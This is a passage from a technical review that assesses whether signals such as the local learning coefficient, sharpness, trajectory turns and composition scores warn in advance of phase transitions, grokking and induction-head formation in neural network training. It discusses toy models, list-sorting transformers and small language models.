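The derivation above assumes that the network's weights already point along the data's modes and only need to grow. From a random start, they must first turn toward those modes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, calculate both stages for large networks, starting one layer at zero and the other at a small random matrix whose squared scale is proportional to ρ. The weights align with the modes in a time that does not depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. A mode of strength x becomes visible in the loss only at about time log(1/ρ)/(2x), in units of τ. For x = 1, that is 9.2 when ρ = 10⁻⁸ and 18.4 when ρ = 10⁻¹⁶. Their simulations with 500 input dimensions, averaged over ten runs, agree with the calculation.

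So alignment can precede the drop in loss by an arbitrarily long time if the initial weights are small enough. It has two weaknesses as a warning. First, the directions align at about the same time whether the loss is about to fall or will stay flat for much longer, so alignment is little better than a warning given at a fixed step. Second, Martin and colleagues measure alignment against the directions that the network is going to learn. Anyone can calculate these from the training data for a linear network, but nobody knows the equivalent directions for a language model's next ability.

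The noise in gradient descent also gives information about a mode, but later. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) prove that the random fluctuation along a mode is largest before the network has fully learned that mode, then dies away. In their four-layer network, the fluctuation peaks while the mode is being learned, so the peak precedes the end of the transition but not its beginning. They also find that noise slows the learning of each mode but doesn't change the order in which the modes are learned.

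### Crossing a barrier by noise

A saddle has a way down, but a network may also sit at a true local minimum with a lower one elsewhere. It then has to climb before it can descend, and only the random variation between training batches can push it uphill. Chemists have long had a theory for this, because molecules must cross an energy barrier to react. The average waiting time is

waiting time ≈ τ₀ · exp(ΔE/T)

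where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature and τ₀ is a constant. This is the Arrhenius law. *Understanding the temperature response of biological systems* (2025) sets out how the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived the same exponential from the motion of a particle under random kicks. In his version the curvature at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier affects only the prefactor. Sharpness at the current weights is therefore a weak guide to the waiting time, which depends mostly on a barrier the network has not yet reached.

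Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, used L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, to create barriers in linear networks with three layers of weights. In these networks, the penalty on a mode of strength a is proportional to a^⅔, which rises very steeply near zero. Growing a mode from zero therefore raises the penalty by more than it reduces the error until the mode is large enough. With two layers, the penalty is proportional to a, and the barrier disappears.

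Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network under a strong penalty until it lost one of its two modes, then weakened the penalty until the two-mode solution was better again. The network kept only one mode for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data), then abruptly recovered the other. A network started from random weights at the same penalty needed about ten epochs, so the long delay came from deliberately trapping the first network in the one-mode solution. The experiment shows that barriers can cause grokking-like delays, but not that they do so in ordinary grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner also cite work by Zhang and colleagues that found no entropy barrier in grokking and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

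In training, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds at each. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991. They kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so they did not test the effect of changing it. The slope implies an effective barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the other dimensions of the network's 170-weight space. Because the escape time depends exponentially on the barrier, an estimate based on the easiest path would have been far too short.

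Even a perfect estimate of the barrier would not predict when a particular run will escape. *Escape driven by α-stable white noises* explains that physicists usually describe this kind of escape with a constant rate, provided that the wait is much longer than the system's other movements take. If the average wait is 10,000 steps, 10% of runs escape within about 1,050 steps and another 10% take more than 23,000. A run that has already waited 20,000 steps has the same 9.5% chance of escaping in the next 1,000 as one that has just arrived. *Mean escape time over a fluctuating barrier* says that the particle typically fluctuates near the bottom of the well for a long time. During that time, no measurement of the current weights can show when the kicks that cause the escape will come. A signal could detect the climb itself, but the climb is short compared with the wait.

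Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to connect this law to the free energy by hypothesising that the time between memorising and grokking depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two states. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. Plotting the logarithm of the delay against the free energy difference gave a negative slope with a low R². Lakkapragada counts this as support, but the formula as written implies a positive slope if the effective temperature is positive. On 60 toy models of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions, and Lakkapragada calls that test inconclusive.

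A deeper problem with the hypothesis is that the waiting time in the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier between two valleys, not on their difference in depth. Two valleys can differ greatly in depth and have only a low barrier between them. Lakkapragada identifies how to estimate the barrier as the main open question. Even without this problem, the test could not have forecast grokking, because it needs the LLC from after the network has grokked.

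### Grokking times calculated in advance

Several papers from 2026 derive the length of the delay in grokking from the equations of training. The one most relevant to early warning is by Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*. Their data have one weak "core" input that always reveals the correct label, of size ε, and d inputs of pure noise. The model multiplies the core input by a product of two weights and each noise input by a single weight. The noise weights quickly fit most of the n training labels by coincidence, which gives high training accuracy and test accuracy near chance. Meanwhile the core strength θ, which would be 1 in a perfect solution, grows along the same logistic curve as a mode in a linear network. When d is smaller than n, its time scale is

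ℓ = n / (2ε(n − d))

With n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, as in one of their experiments, ℓ is 500 units of training time. By their formula, the core strength θ can rise for a long time with little effect on test accuracy, which is only about 63% at θ = 0.5 and reaches 95% at θ = 0.83. If θ starts at 0.01, it reaches 0.5 at about 2,300 time units, and test accuracy reaches 95% at about 3,100. Measuring θ would therefore give a substantial lead over test accuracy. But once the noise weights have settled, the model's training loss is proportional to (1 − θ)², so it has fallen by three quarters when θ is 0.5, and tracking it would give the same warning without measuring anything inside the network.

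The lead is much longer when the number of noise inputs approaches the number of examples. Gning and Dohmatob prove that test accuracy then trails the core strength by an extra delay of about ½ℓ·log(n/(n − d)), which becomes much longer than ℓ. The network learns the feature early, but even a small remaining contribution from the noise inputs is enough to make its answers wrong. The saddle account's limit on the lead therefore applies to the loss of the mode being learned, while test accuracy can lag far behind both the core strength and that loss.

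Their model groks without weight decay, and they state the conditions under which it must grok. Weight decay lengthens the delay, and too much of it prevents the network from reaching the target accuracy. With the settings above, a decay of 0.001 is enough to prevent it from reaching a 95% target.

Other calculations attribute the delay to weight decay. Once the network fits its training data, the loss gradient almost vanishes, and weight decay slowly shrinks the parts of the weights that the training data do not constrain. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves these dynamics exactly for linear models and finds a delay proportional to (1 − momentum)/(learning rate × weight decay). Measured delays on modular addition followed the same scaling.

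*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests a related law in which the delay also depends on how far the weights have to shrink. With ten seeds at each of eight decay strengths, the results were:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked, of 10 | Mean grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 at each | none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
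| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | none |

Under the law, the delay should be constant once adjusted for decay strength and shrinkage. The adjusted delay fell from 625 to 434 as decay strength rose from 0.1 to 1.0, so the law is roughly right. The failures at low decay do not contradict Gning and Dohmatob. By the law's scaling, grokking at a decay of 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps, so the runs may have ended too soon. The two accounts also describe different slow processes, the growth of a weak feature in one and the shrinking of excess weight in the other.

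If weight decay determines when grokking happens, the weight norm should fall before test accuracy rises, and a developer who knew the final norm could estimate the delay. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) makes a similar prediction. It treats grokking as the moment when a shrinking quantity crosses a threshold, and sets the threshold from a single training configuration. Its predictions for 26 held-out runs were off by 17.7% on average, over a 41-fold range of delays. Runs that differ only in their random seed vary by about 20%, so there was little room for improvement. The paper adds that crossing the threshold is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. In Golwala's runs, by contrast, the norm passed its threshold only after grokking.

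An accurate delay law does not show that the network reorganised internally. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports that the same scaling appears in models whose features never change, and cites a proof of grokking in ridge regression, a linear method that learns no features. Such models have no new internal structure for a signal to detect.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists rely on a different argument for early warning. Imagine a lake that returns to its usual state after each small disturbance. If x is its distance from that state, then

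dx/dt = −k·x + noise

where k is the speed of recovery. As the lake approaches a tipping point at which the usual state stops being stable, k falls to zero. This is critical slowing down. It makes two quantities rise. The variance of x is proportional to 1/k, and the correlation between readings one time unit apart is e^(−k). If k falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the variance rises tenfold and the correlation goes from 0.905 to 0.990. Both can be measured without knowing what will happen at the tipping point.

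The argument applies only to a state that is stable at first and loses its stability gradually. A network on a saddle is already unstable, so it has no recovery speed that could fall. A network behind a barrier is stable until the moment it escapes, so k need not change, and the variance and correlation give no warning. The populations that Boettiger and Hastings simulated were also stable until they escaped.

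The closest analogue for neural networks is a theory by Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*. Yang attaches a small clustering model to a network's hidden states without influencing its training. While the hidden states are bunched together, all the cluster centres sit at the same point, and that arrangement is stable. Once the hidden states have spread out enough, it becomes unstable and the centres start to separate. Their separation y follows

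dy/dt = (β − β_c)·y − α·y³ + noise

Here β measures how tight the clusters are, α is a positive constant, and the critical value β_c is one over the largest variance of the hidden states in any direction. The growth rate β − β_c is zero at the crossing, just as k is zero at the lake's tipping point.

However, the crossing marks only the start of instability, and visible change can come much later. In Yang's grokking experiment on modular arithmetic, the ratio β/β_c passed 1 within about 40 steps, but test accuracy did not move until roughly step 8,500. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, which scaled roughly as the decay strength to the power −1.23 across six strengths. None of the three runs without weight decay escaped the plateau.

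Yang presents the ratio as an early-warning indicator, but it crosses its threshold almost at the start of training, long before grokking, so it is little help in predicting when grokking will occur. Yang's account of the plateau suggests that the runs without weight decay crossed the threshold too. If they did, the ratio also gave three false alarms.

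## Toy models whose transitions are known exactly

In 2023, Chen and colleagues catalogued 18 families of solutions, and the loss at each one, for the toy model of superposition with six features and two hidden dimensions. They could therefore identify which solution a training run had reached and which one it moved to next. In most other networks, the main evidence of a transition is a bend in a curve.

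### Squares, pentagons and hexagons

The network returns ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x holds the six feature values, the six columns of W are the arrows in the plane, and b holds one bias per output. Each training example has exactly one active feature, with a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. Each feature the network ignores adds about 0.056 to the loss, because it is active in one example in six and its squared value then averages ⅓.

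The square represents four features perfectly and leaves out two, so its loss is 0.111. The pentagon leaves out one feature, which accounts for 0.056 of its loss of 0.069. The rest comes from crowding. Neighbouring arrows are only 72° apart, so each active feature leaks into its neighbours' outputs, and the negative biases that suppress the leak also distort the correct output. The hexagon represents all six features, so all of its loss comes from crowding.

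Squares and pentagons also have a variant in which the network always outputs 1/12, the feature's average value, for an ignored feature. In the pentagon, this lowers the loss by 0.007 but raises the LLC by 1.5, because it fixes three parameters that the plain pentagon leaves free.

| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one constant guess | 0.10417 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
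| Pentagon with a constant guess | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

### The critical sample size

The predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples depends heavily on the constant term in the free energy formula. If we keep only the leading terms, the switch comes where

n · 0.02055 = 1.5 · log n

so n/log n is 73 and n is about 445, well below the 600 to 700 seen in the sampled posterior. Chen and colleagues estimated the constant from the prior, which favours weights near zero. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so it pays a penalty. They acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood and that they assume the prior makes the largest contribution. Other contributions, such as the curvature around each solution, could be of similar size. Each unit added to the constant moves the predicted switch by about 55 examples, so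 the close match at 601 is partly luck.

The prediction also depends on how the loss is normalised. The probability model that Chen and colleagues write down has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but the losses in their table leave it out. We can check this with the square, whose tabulated loss in the five-feature version of the model is 0.0667, exactly the plain squared error from ignoring one feature in five. Restoring the ½ halves the gap between the two solutions and roughly doubles the answer:

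| Loss | Leading terms only | With the prior's constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, as tabulated | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error, as in the stated model | 1,010 | 1,317 |

Only the top right figure agrees with the sampled posterior. The simplest explanation is that the sampler also used plain squared error. Otherwise, the neglected parts of the constant would have to differ by about 6 units between the two solutions. The experiment supports the formula, though less precisely than one might conclude from comparing 601 with the range 600 to 700.

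Other checks also succeeded. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as predicted, and the square with a constant guess never dominated, although its loss is lower than the plain square's. But sampling broke down on large datasets. At 4,000 examples, most chains began near the pentagon with a constant guess and rarely left it, even though the hexagon has a lower loss.

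### Opposing staircases

Chen and colleagues then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started one set of runs at a square with a little random noise added, because this made transitions easier to observe. Each run lasted 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. They started a separate set of 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The runs settled on plateaus whose losses matched the catalogued solutions. The longest sequence they observed went from one square to another, then to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with a constant guess.

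Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, a pattern called "opposing staircases". For example, the step from the square with one constant guess to the pentagon lowers the loss by 0.035 and raises the LLC by about 2. One would expect this rise from counting parameters, since representing another feature means fixing more of the weights.

The staircases do not show that the LLC changes first. Chen and colleagues describe the two changes as simultaneous and do not measure an offset. Their plots could not show a small one, because they estimated the LLC every 30 epochs and smoothed it over six estimates. This spreads a sudden jump over about 150 epochs, or 7,500 training steps. An apparent lead or lag of a few thousand steps could therefore come entirely from the smoothing.

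The staircase picture implies that the LLC is constant while the network sits at one solution. If so, it gives no sign that the plateau is about to end. The plots are also of little use for judging false alarms. Apart from the example in their main text, Chen and colleagues show only the seven runs, out of 30 seeds, that had a transition. Plots of the other 23 would show whether the estimate sometimes jumps when the loss does not.

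### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues used these runs to test their hypothesis that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. For each of the eight kinds of transition they observed, they checked whether the free energies of the two solutions cross at some sample size. They found a crossing for six. The analysis was inconclusive for the other two, which involve very degenerate squares, because any crossing would occur at very small sample sizes.

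This is weaker support than it seems, because the test mostly restates the observation that the loss falls while the LLC rises. When a transition lowers the loss, the leading terms give a crossing whenever the LLC rises, and it rose in every case. For most of the squares, the LLC values also came from the same estimator that produced the staircases.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that the pentagon never became the hexagon in training because the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, which would make the move possible but very unlikely at any one step.

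Gradient descent also sometimes moves to a solution with lower posterior probability. Under the free energy formula with the paper's constants, the pentagon with a constant guess is never the most probable solution, because the plain pentagon is more probable below about 1,590 examples and the hexagon is more probable above about 200. At the 1,000 examples used in training, it is about 30 times less probable than the plain pentagon, yet some runs moved to it from the plain pentagon. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which requires only that the two solutions swap order in posterior probability at some sample size, not necessarily the size of the training set. For the same reason, the hypothesis cannot be used to predict which transition a run will make next.

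Other papers discuss the same gap between training and the posterior. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that the weights found by gradient descent are not necessarily the most probable ones, but considers singular learning theory a useful guide in practice. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes adjusting a region's posterior probability for its accessibility to gradient descent, which depends on the learning coefficient. This correction describes where training ends up after a long time, so it does not give the timing of transitions.

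*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports that a Bayesian theory of attention heads that copy tokens (copy heads) agrees with training by Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. But the agreement relies on discarding runs that got stuck at poor minima. In the toy model, the same filter would discard every run that settled at a pentagon. A developer cannot apply such a filter in advance, because the developer is partly trying to find out whether a run is stuck.

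### The same toy model with a falling LLC

In 2026, Shirodkar and Narayanan used the toy model to test their own signals, which they compute from the network's activations and gradients. They also trained a network with six features and two hidden dimensions, and the main transition came near step 250 of a 20,000-step run. They compared the network at step 0 with the network at step 250:

| Quantity | Step 0 | Step 250 | Change |
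|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0013 | 0.00082 | down 37% |
| LLC estimate | 0.243 | 0.075 | down 3.3-fold |
| Smallest singular value of the hidden activations | 0.30 | 2.39 | up 8-fold |
| Smallest eigenvalue of the gradient matrix | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | down 540-fold |

Here the LLC fell as the loss fell, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The 2023 runs began at a square, which already represents four features, and moved between solutions that constrained more and more of the weights, whereas the 2026 comparison began with an untrained network. If feature values are uniform between 0 and 1, a network that returned only zeros would have a loss of about 0.0014, so the untrained network was hardly better than that at step 0. An untrained network is not at a minimum, so its LLC is not well defined, and the estimate can fall early in training for reasons unrelated to polygons.

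Shirodkar and Narayanan also used different data, with each feature active only once in a thousand examples, so over 99% of their inputs were blank. They weighted errors on some features more heavily than others and trained with Adam. With so few active features, changing the weights barely affects the average loss, and the sampler's pull back to its starting point probably dominates the estimate. The values also suggest this, because a pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a single quartic direction contributes ¼, so an estimate of 0.075 is hard to read as a count of the directions that matter. It may be closer to a rescaled curvature. They did not vary these differences one at a time while measuring the LLC, so this explanation of the reversed sign remains a conjecture.

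This comparison cannot show that any signal changed before the loss, because the loss and all the signals changed between two checkpoints and the table does not give the order. Shirodkar and Narayanan call it a static comparison. The 540-fold change is also weak evidence that the signal could give a warning, because a quantity near zero can change by a large factor without any practical consequence. An alarm would need a threshold, and setting one requires knowing how much the quantity varies between runs, which a single run cannot show.

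The two spectral signals also moved in opposite directions, although the theory behind them predicts that they shrink together as a network approaches a degenerate minimum. In a follow-up with five seeds at each of six sparsity levels, Shirodkar and Narayanan tracked closely related quantities through training. For the network with six features and two hidden dimensions, the average rank correlation between these quantities was −0.68 when features were active 95% of the time and +0.84 when they were active 10% of the time, so the relationship depends strongly on the data. These correlations measure whether the two quantities move in the same direction, but not whether either moves before the loss.

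Some transitions in the toy model have no timing to measure because they don't happen during training. For example, *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) compares separately trained networks to study a transition that appears as the network gets wider.

### Learning to sort lists

Transformers trained to sort lists offer a slightly more realistic test. Unlike the polygon solutions, their solutions are not known in advance, but the networks are small enough to inspect directly. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. Each head has one circuit that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. They tracked the loss, the LLC and the circuit rank, which is the sum of the ranks of these circuits'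 matrices.

During the first hundred or so steps, the loss fell steeply and the LLC rose, as in the 2023 polygon runs. Both then stayed roughly flat while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in the same run, the heads divided the numbers between them, which the researchers call vocabulary splitting. The loss fell again, and this time the LLC fell too.

The later fall is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. A new solution with both a lower loss and a lower LLC beats the old one at every sample size, so the two never swap places unless the constant term favours the old one enough to reverse the order. The hypothesis may also hold if the heads divide the numbers too gradually for the change to count as a transition.

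The study gives little evidence on whether the LLC changes before a transition, because the researchers placed the stage boundaries partly by eye, using the loss, the LLC and the circuits together. The LLC can hardly be shown to anticipate a stage if a bend in the LLC helps determine when that stage begins. The problem is clearest in a network trained on lists whose numbers lie closer together, where one head eventually stopped helping to copy numbers and began to suppress the other head's copying. The researchers place the start of this stage at the LLC's minimum and describe the approach to it as gradual.

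Removing layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activations inside the network, separated the falls in circuit rank and LLC. The circuit rank fell substantially while the network was only 20% accurate, and the LLC began to fall later, when vocabulary splitting occurred. The researchers attribute the early fall in circuit rank to weight decay, which was simplifying the network before it had learned to sort. A developer who used that fall as a warning might get the same warning from any network trained with strong enough weight decay.

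The LLC may also give a false alarm. Vocabulary splitting cannot happen in a one-head network, which has no second head to divide the numbers with, but the LLC still fell slightly during training. The fall was smaller than in the two-head networks, so a threshold might separate the two cases, but the researchers did not set one.

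## Induction heads and in-context regression in small transformers

In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues applied the LLC, previously used on toy models, to transformers that learn recognisable skills. They trained one transformer on ordinary text and another on small regression problems, estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout, and used its plateaus to mark the boundaries between training stages. Because nobody has catalogued the solutions these networks can reach, the researchers checked that each stage was real by looking for a change in what the network could do or in how its attention heads worked.

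### A language model with three million parameters

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads each, without the feed-forward layers that most transformers have. About 16% of its 3,355,016 parameters are in the heads. Most of the others turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. The model trained for 50,000 steps on the Pile, a large public text dataset.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
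|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

The boundary at step 900 has the best support. At that step, the model's predictions came closest to bigram statistics, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Removing the positional embedding, which records where each token stands in the text, barely changed the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. Both measurements are consistent with a model that first predicts from the current token alone, which doesn't require positions, and then starts to learn phrases, which does.

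For the later boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues scored the heads on sequences of random tokens. One score measures how much a head attends to the previous token. The other measures how much a head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, as an induction head does. Two first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The induction scores of two second-layer heads began to rise after step 8,500, and in-context learning improved over the same period.

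These checks support the view that the boundaries mark when real changes happen, but a plateau does not obviously give advance warning of a change. The researchers describe a boundary as the point where structures finish forming. By the plateau at step 17,000, the induction heads had been growing for 8,500 steps, and a test for in-context learning would already have detected it.

The first version of the paper covers one language model and five regression models trained from different seeds, and a later version has five of each. In the regression models, the stage boundaries moved slightly from seed to seed but always came in the same order, which is good evidence that the stages are real. But a developer repeating a familiar training recipe could predict the boundaries from the previous run, so an early-warning signal has to improve on that prediction.

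### A regression model with fifty thousand parameters

In the regression task, a hidden rule multiplies each of four input numbers by its own coefficient and adds up the results, with a little noise. The network sees up to eight examples of the rule and predicts the output for each input from the examples before it. The rule changes with every sequence, so the network has to work it out from the examples instead of storing it in the weights.

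| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | to predict roughly zero, the best guess without any examples |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | to infer the rule from the examples |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | to do better on typical inputs, at the cost of extreme ones |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same, while more of the network shuts down |
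| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | little, as training converges |

In-context learning emerged in the first half of the long second stage. By about step 23,000, the benefit of the later examples had stopped growing, although the model kept getting more out of the first four. The boundary at step 40,000 is therefore a poor estimate of when the model learned the skill that the stage is named after. If the event were defined as the first clear sign of in-context learning, the plateau would come tens of thousands of steps after it.

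The long fall in the LLC after step 40,000 coincides with what Hoogland and colleagues call layer norm collapse. Layer normalisation multiplies each activation by a learned weight. If that weight goes to zero, the weights that connect the activation to the next layer no longer have any effect. When the next layer has D outputs, D of these weights become free to take any value, and the LLC should drop by D/2. The collapse happened even though training used no weight decay or other explicit penalty on the weights.

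Whether the LLC moved before the collapse depends on how the collapse is dated. The researchers place its beginning between steps 23,000 and 40,000, in which case the LLC lagged, since it turned at step 40,000. They also report that the first layer norm weights reached zero between steps 80,000 and 126,000, and by that measure the LLC led by at least 40,000 steps. The counting argument works only for weights that are exactly zero, so it cannot explain why the LLC was already falling at step 60,000. The token embedding had begun to lose one of its five dimensions earlier, during the second stage, and this may have contributed to the fall. The researchers say that establishing the link between any of these collapses and the LLC is beyond the scope of their paper.

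### How a plateau becomes a boundary

Many of the dates in the two tables depend on choices in the plateau procedure. Hoogland and colleagues compute the slope of the smoothed LLC curve against the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC changes more slowly later in training. Where the LLC switches between rising and falling, the slope passes through zero and the boundary is easy to place. Where one rising stage follows another, the slope only dips, and they count the low point as a boundary if the slope there is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

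Four of the eight boundaries, at steps 900 and 17,000 in the language model and steps 1,000 and 126,000 in the regression model, are dips of this kind or the equivalent between two falling stages. Only these four move if one measures the slope per step instead of per unit of log-step. The log-slope is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same places, but their low points differ. With a looser tolerance, the regression model gains four more candidate boundaries, at about steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000.

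The researchers point out that once someone has fixed these settings, the procedure needs no further judgement. That is a fair response to the criticism that the boundaries are drawn by eye. But it doesn't help a developer during a run, who would have to fix the settings before seeing the curve.

The estimates also take a lot of computation, which the researchers found grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The language model took 200 GPU hours. With the same number of checkpoints and samples, a model a thousand times larger, which is still small by current standards, would take about 200,000.

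### Trajectory turns against the boundaries

The first version of the paper also gives the steps at which the output trajectory turns. The table treats each turn as an alarm and the stage boundary as the event, so a positive number means the turn came before the boundary. The last column gives what the researchers call the turn's range of influence, the period in which the outputs circle the turn's centre at a nearly constant distance.

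| Model | Trajectory turn | Stage boundary | Lead of the turn | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500 | −500 | 6,500 to 10,000 |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,000 | −700 | 17,500 to 25,000 |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,000 | −1,500 | 1,800 to 2,600 |
| Regression | 34,500 | 40,000 | +5,500 | 30,000 to 40,000 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 126,000 | +19,900 | 90,000 to 125,000 |
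| Regression | 168,900 | 320,000 | +151,100 | 150,000 to 190,000 |

Three turns lag their boundary and three lead it. Both turns in the language model lag, as does one of the four in the regression model. The lead of 151,100 steps is doubtful because Hoogland and colleagues never match that turn to the boundary at 320,000. They suggest it may mark an extra boundary in the middle of the stage. If that boundary is the weak plateau near 220,000, the lead shrinks to 51,100 steps. Measured against the previous boundary, at 126,000, the same turn lags by 42,900 steps.

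The ranges of influence also differ between the two models. In the language model, they start at the boundary or a few hundred steps after it. In the regression model, the two ranges around the boundaries at steps 40,000 and 126,000 end almost exactly at those boundaries. A developer who saw the network start circling would therefore not know whether a boundary had just passed or was about to come.

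There are good reasons to think that the turns are not artefacts of smoothing. If every turn is centred on the same point in output space, then along each principal component the trajectory must either be momentarily stationary or have the same coordinate as that point. In the regression model, the pairs of values that should agree were 45 and 45, 64 and 61, and 68 and 63. In the language model, they were 109 and 99, −31 and −21, and 33 and 33. These matches are rough and have no error bars, but smoothing would not produce them automatically.

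The meaning of the turns is also partly clear. Around the language model's turn at step 17,700, the central point gives extreme scores to places in a text where a pair of tokens is about to repeat, which is where an induction head can predict the next token. For the turn at step 7,000, it gives high scores to tokens that begin a new word. The researchers suggest that the network circles a rule of thumb it can learn quickly, such as "keep words short", and turns when it has got all it can from the rule while slower learning continues elsewhere.

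If they are right, a turn in the trajectory marks the end of learning a skill, so it should come after the skill appears. The turn at step 17,700 fits this, since it comes 9,200 steps after the induction heads began to form. Olsson and colleagues saw a sharp corner in the same place in the trajectories of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Hoogland and colleagues used more closely spaced checkpoints and found a smooth bend there instead.

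### Sharpness and the weight norm

The sharpness measures are the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the regression model's Hessian, estimated on 1,024 samples. Sharpness and the LLC rose together early in the second stage. Sharpness began to fall at around step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising until step 40,000. Both then fell until around step 120,000, when sharpness began to rise again and the LLC kept falling for another 200,000 steps.

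The first version of the paper says that sharpness revealed two of the four boundaries, but the later version says it revealed only one. The change shows how loose the matching is. Sharpness turned down 20,000 steps before the boundary at step 40,000 and turned up 6,000 steps before the one at step 126,000. These turns could be read as early signals or as misses.

The model's behaviour is a better standard than the LLC. The downturn near step 20,000 came before the later examples stopped improving the model's accuracy, at about step 23,000. That is a possible lead of 3,000 steps, or 13%, although both step numbers are approximate and a downturn is visible only some time after it happens. On this evidence I would not say that the LLC tracked in-context learning better than sharpness did.

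Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the LLC scales better, because the computation it requires grows linearly with the number of parameters, while that for a full Hessian grows with the square. But the trace and largest eigenvalue don't require the full Hessian. Standard software, including the package they used, estimates both from repeated gradient calculations.

The researchers plot the weight norm and its slope beside the loss and the LLC for both models, but they neither date its turning points nor use it to draw stage boundaries, so the study reports no lead or lag for it. That comparison would have been useful, because the norm takes almost no compute and is the obvious baseline. Layer norm collapse might not show up clearly in the weight norm, since many of the layer norm weights shrank to zero while the accompanying biases spread out.

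### The fall in the LLC before induction heads

The most promising case for a lead comes from the language model, whose LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, before the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. If the LLC's peak at step 6,500 counts as the warning, it came 2,000 steps before the heads began to form and 10,500 steps before they were complete. Those leads are 24% and 62% of the training steps up to each point.

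The look-ahead problem weakens both figures, because the peak could be recognized only from the fall that followed it, and that fall was small. The LLC rose by 48.9 from the start of training to its peak, then dropped by 1.57, about 3% of the rise. With the researchers' multiplier of 21.7, this drop means that perturbing the weights raised the loss by 0.07 nats less than at the peak.

Noise could easily hide a change of that size. In the regression model, repeated estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2. If the language model's estimates were a quarter as noisy, the difference between two single readings would have a standard deviation of about 1.5, as large as the whole fall. More samples or more checkpoints would reduce the noise but add compute or delay. A cautious detector might confirm the fall only when it was complete, at step 8,500. That would be too late to warn of the start of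 induction head formation, but still 8,500 steps before it finished. However, the induction score was also starting to rise at that point, so a direct test of the heads would have given the same warning.

The researchers also trained a one-layer version of the model, which cannot form an induction head because it has no earlier layer for the previous-token head. Its LLC still fell between steps 400 and 900, so a developer who took a fall in the LLC as a sign of coming induction heads would have raised a false alarm.

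A more modest reading is that the fall precedes some kind of change. Hoogland and colleagues note that in both models it came before a noticeable bump in the loss curve. This is the closest the paper comes to observing a lead, but it is only two cases, and they give no offset in steps. The signal was also inconsistent. Both models finished learning bigrams and began to use positions at step 900, but the LLC fell just before that step in the one-layer model and rose right up to it in the two-layer model.

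Another signal, the composition score, moved much earlier. It is computed from the weights alone and measures how strongly a head in one layer reads from the part of the internal state that a head in an earlier layer writes to. The two heads that became induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads soon after step 900, about 7,600 steps before their attention patterns changed. The researchers conclude that the foundations of the induction circuit formed well before outputs or attention measurably changed.

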